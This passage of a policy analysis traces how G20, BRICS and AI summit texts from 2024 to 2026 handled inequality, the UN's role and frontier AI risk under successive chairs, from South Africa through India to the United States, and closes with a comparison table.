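South Africa took over the G20 in December 2024 and set up the AI task force that the leaders had mentioned in Rio. The task force's meeting in Cape Town in September 2025 ended in a chair's statement, as the digital ministers' meeting had the day before, according to the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair’s Statement* (2025). A chair's statement carries less weight than a declaration because the members haven't adopted it.

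In the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), South Africa reused the Maceió ministers' formula for AI policy, "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly", and welcomed the same two UN resolutions. It also supported global AI governance with the "meaningful participation of developing countries". This meant taking part in decisions about AI, whereas at Maceió the ministers had wanted developing countries to participate in developing and using it.

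The task force also cautiously addressed newer systems. An annex refers to a UNESCO toolkit that presents "agentic AI", meaning systems that act with some independence, as a challenge for data governance. It doesn't discuss what such systems might do if nobody could stop them.

The leaders' declaration from Johannesburg in November 2025 repeated the Rio declaration's position on who should govern AI. The G20 (2025) again wanted to include the voices of developed and developing countries and placed the UN "alongside other relevant existing fora". The UN's role did not grow even though the United States had boycotted the summit, perhaps because other members did not want it to, or because the drafters copied a sentence that everyone had accepted before.

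South Africa made more progress on resources. The leaders welcomed an "AI for Africa" initiative, which the African Union had developed with the presidency, and encouraged access to computing power, training and representative data. They also wanted "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" and voluntary financial contributions. Computing power had returned to the leaders' text a year after they dropped it. This time they specified a region to benefit, but did not specify a sum or name a donor.

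### New Delhi and the missing UN

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Lula went to New Delhi to argue for digital sovereignty and multilateralism, the principle that states make decisions together through bodies such as the UN. The summit looked like a good opportunity to make that case because the host was a large developing country.

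However, the declaration from the 2026 AI Impact Summit doesn't mention the UN. Its signatories called for companies, researchers and civil society groups to take part alongside governments ("multistakeholder engagement") "while respecting national sovereignty". They also wanted more affordable access to AI resources so that all countries could develop and use AI.

Brazilian critics saw the choice of model as a defeat. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist quoted in Tech Policy Press, argued that it prepared the way for deals between big technology companies and major states, with the Global South as a consumer and supplier of data. Lula was reluctant to sign, according to a report cited in the same article, but Brazil endorsed the text.

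The multistakeholder model has advantages. Companies know things about their models that no government does, and a purely intergovernmental process can exclude the unions and campaign groups that contributed to Brazil's own G20 work. But the participants are rarely equal. Civil society groups complained that organisers in New Delhi kept them out of meetings between company heads and heads of state.

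India also had its own priorities, which shows that developing countries that want a say in AI rules can disagree about what those rules should be. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who attended, described an industrial policy of minerals, chips, data centres and training that was close to what the United States wanted. India joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, while Brazil did not take part in the talks on it.

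The declaration's weak wording probably helped it attract signatures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The official list has 89 endorsers, including Brazil, China and the United States but not South Africa. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 endorsers.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, although the summit series began as meetings about AI safety. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) credits India with having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development. That is generous, because a wider lens would still include those risks.

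### The United States takes the chair

The United States has held the G20 presidency since December 2025. Its closest counterpart to the Maceió meeting was an Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House science and technology office hosted it, according to the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

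Just before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to govern AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety. The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video. In 2024, Brazil had also put OpenAI and Google on the programme of a public seminar rather than a ministers' meeting.

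G20 ministers agreed on a joint statement on the second day (G20, 2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) described it as a consensus that overcame political differences. The ministers call on members to make their own policies and keep national control over the rules for new technologies, though members may still take part in international talks. They do not mention the UN, inequality or a digital divide. They mention developing countries once, in a sentence about helping them run intellectual property systems.

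The statement centers on the "Carolina Principles", which encourage governments to fund basic research, speed up the path from testing to market, and rely on existing rules for each sector. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* presents this as a call to refrain from regulation that would hinder innovation. The statement's wording is milder than that headline, because governments may still write new rules but should focus them on problems that existing ones can't address. The ministers also didn't adopt an explicit ban on new international bodies. The statement leaves AI governance to each country, so the United States had little need for one.

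China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). In their section on standards, the ministers didn't mention the UN and wrote that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Brazil was present, since Jiang met the head of its delegation, but what it argued for does not appear to be public.

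Under the American chair, the ministers also dropped "safe" from the familiar phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States had introduced.

That week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, Stan reported.

### The December summit

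G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by President Trump's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic. *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (The Miami Focal, 2026) reports that officials still have disagreements to resolve at a last round of talks from 10 to 12 December. No draft of a leaders' text appears to be public.

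The best guide to the agenda is an unofficial volume, Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), produced with the G20 Research Group. It is organised around growth, energy and technology. Its technology theme includes support for "super intelligence", the kind of AI that the summary of Brazil's 2024 seminar had contrasted with AI for real needs.

AI rules may not get much attention at the Miami summit. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. If the two leaders discuss AI, they might settle more between themselves than the other members could add to a joint text. Lula had wanted the Global South included in talks with both powers.

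Menéndez reports in *G20 en Doral* that Lula is on the list of expected guests but South Africa is not. In Johannesburg, the leaders had committed to all members participating "on an equal footing" in all G20 events. A year later, South Africa, a founding member, has lost the most basic means of having a say, a seat at the summit.

### How much depended on the chair

| Text | Chair or host | Inequality | Who should govern AI | Frontier or catastrophic risk |
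|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio leaders' declaration, November 2024 | Brazil | Use technology to reduce it; digital divides are growing | More talks, with the voices of developing countries; the UN as one forum among several | None |
| Three-country statement, November 2024 | Brazil, India and South Africa | Technology can reduce it "if equitably deployed" | Not addressed | None; "frontier" refers only to models' training data |
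| BRICS statement, July 2025 | Brazil | Close technology gaps; avoid AGI in few hands | The UN at the core, with a role in decisions for developing countries | AGI as a source of inequality; misuse for fraud and cyberattacks |
| AI task force statement, September 2025 | South Africa | "Equitable" AI, with compute and data for Africa | "Meaningful participation" of developing countries; each jurisdiction may regulate | None |
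| Johannesburg leaders' declaration, November 2025 | South Africa | Use AI to reduce it; compute, data and training for Africa | Almost the same as Rio | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | Affordable access to AI resources; no mention of inequality | "Multistakeholder" cooperation and national sovereignty; no mention of the UN | None |
| Chapel Hill statement, September 2026 | United States | Benefits for "all our peoples"; no mention of inequality | National governments; no mention of the UN | None |

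It clearly mattered a great deal which country held the chair. Reducing inequality was an aim of the leaders' texts under Brazil and South Africa, but it disappeared from the ministers' text within a year of the chair passing to the United States. The United States seems to have faced few consequences for dropping it, even though repetition was supposed to make G20 language hard to drop. A government opposed to new AI rules could accept the phrases that survived, such as "risk-based", "human-centric" and "applicable legal frameworks".

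Brazil's framing also depended on which countries it was negotiating with. Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025, but it got a central role for the UN and strong language on concentration only in BRICS. The comparison is imperfect because the two texts also differ in date and purpose, but it supports the idea that Brazil's partners, rather than its own caution, kept the G20 texts weak.

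India's case showed that having a host from the Global South was not enough to secure such a text. The United States was not always an obstacle. Under President Biden, it had led the UN resolution that the ministers at Maceió drew on, and Brazil's presidency happened to fall while his government was willing to sign one.

Brazil had much less to do with the absence of frontier risk. The South African, Indian and American texts also omit frontier risk, and the BRICS leaders came closest to including it when Brazil was chair. Britain is due to chair the G20 in 2027 and South Korea in 2028. Both have hosted AI safety summits, so the subject may have a better chance of being included then. Brazil will negotiate as an ordinary member and will have to persuade those chairs that developing countries should help decide which risks count.
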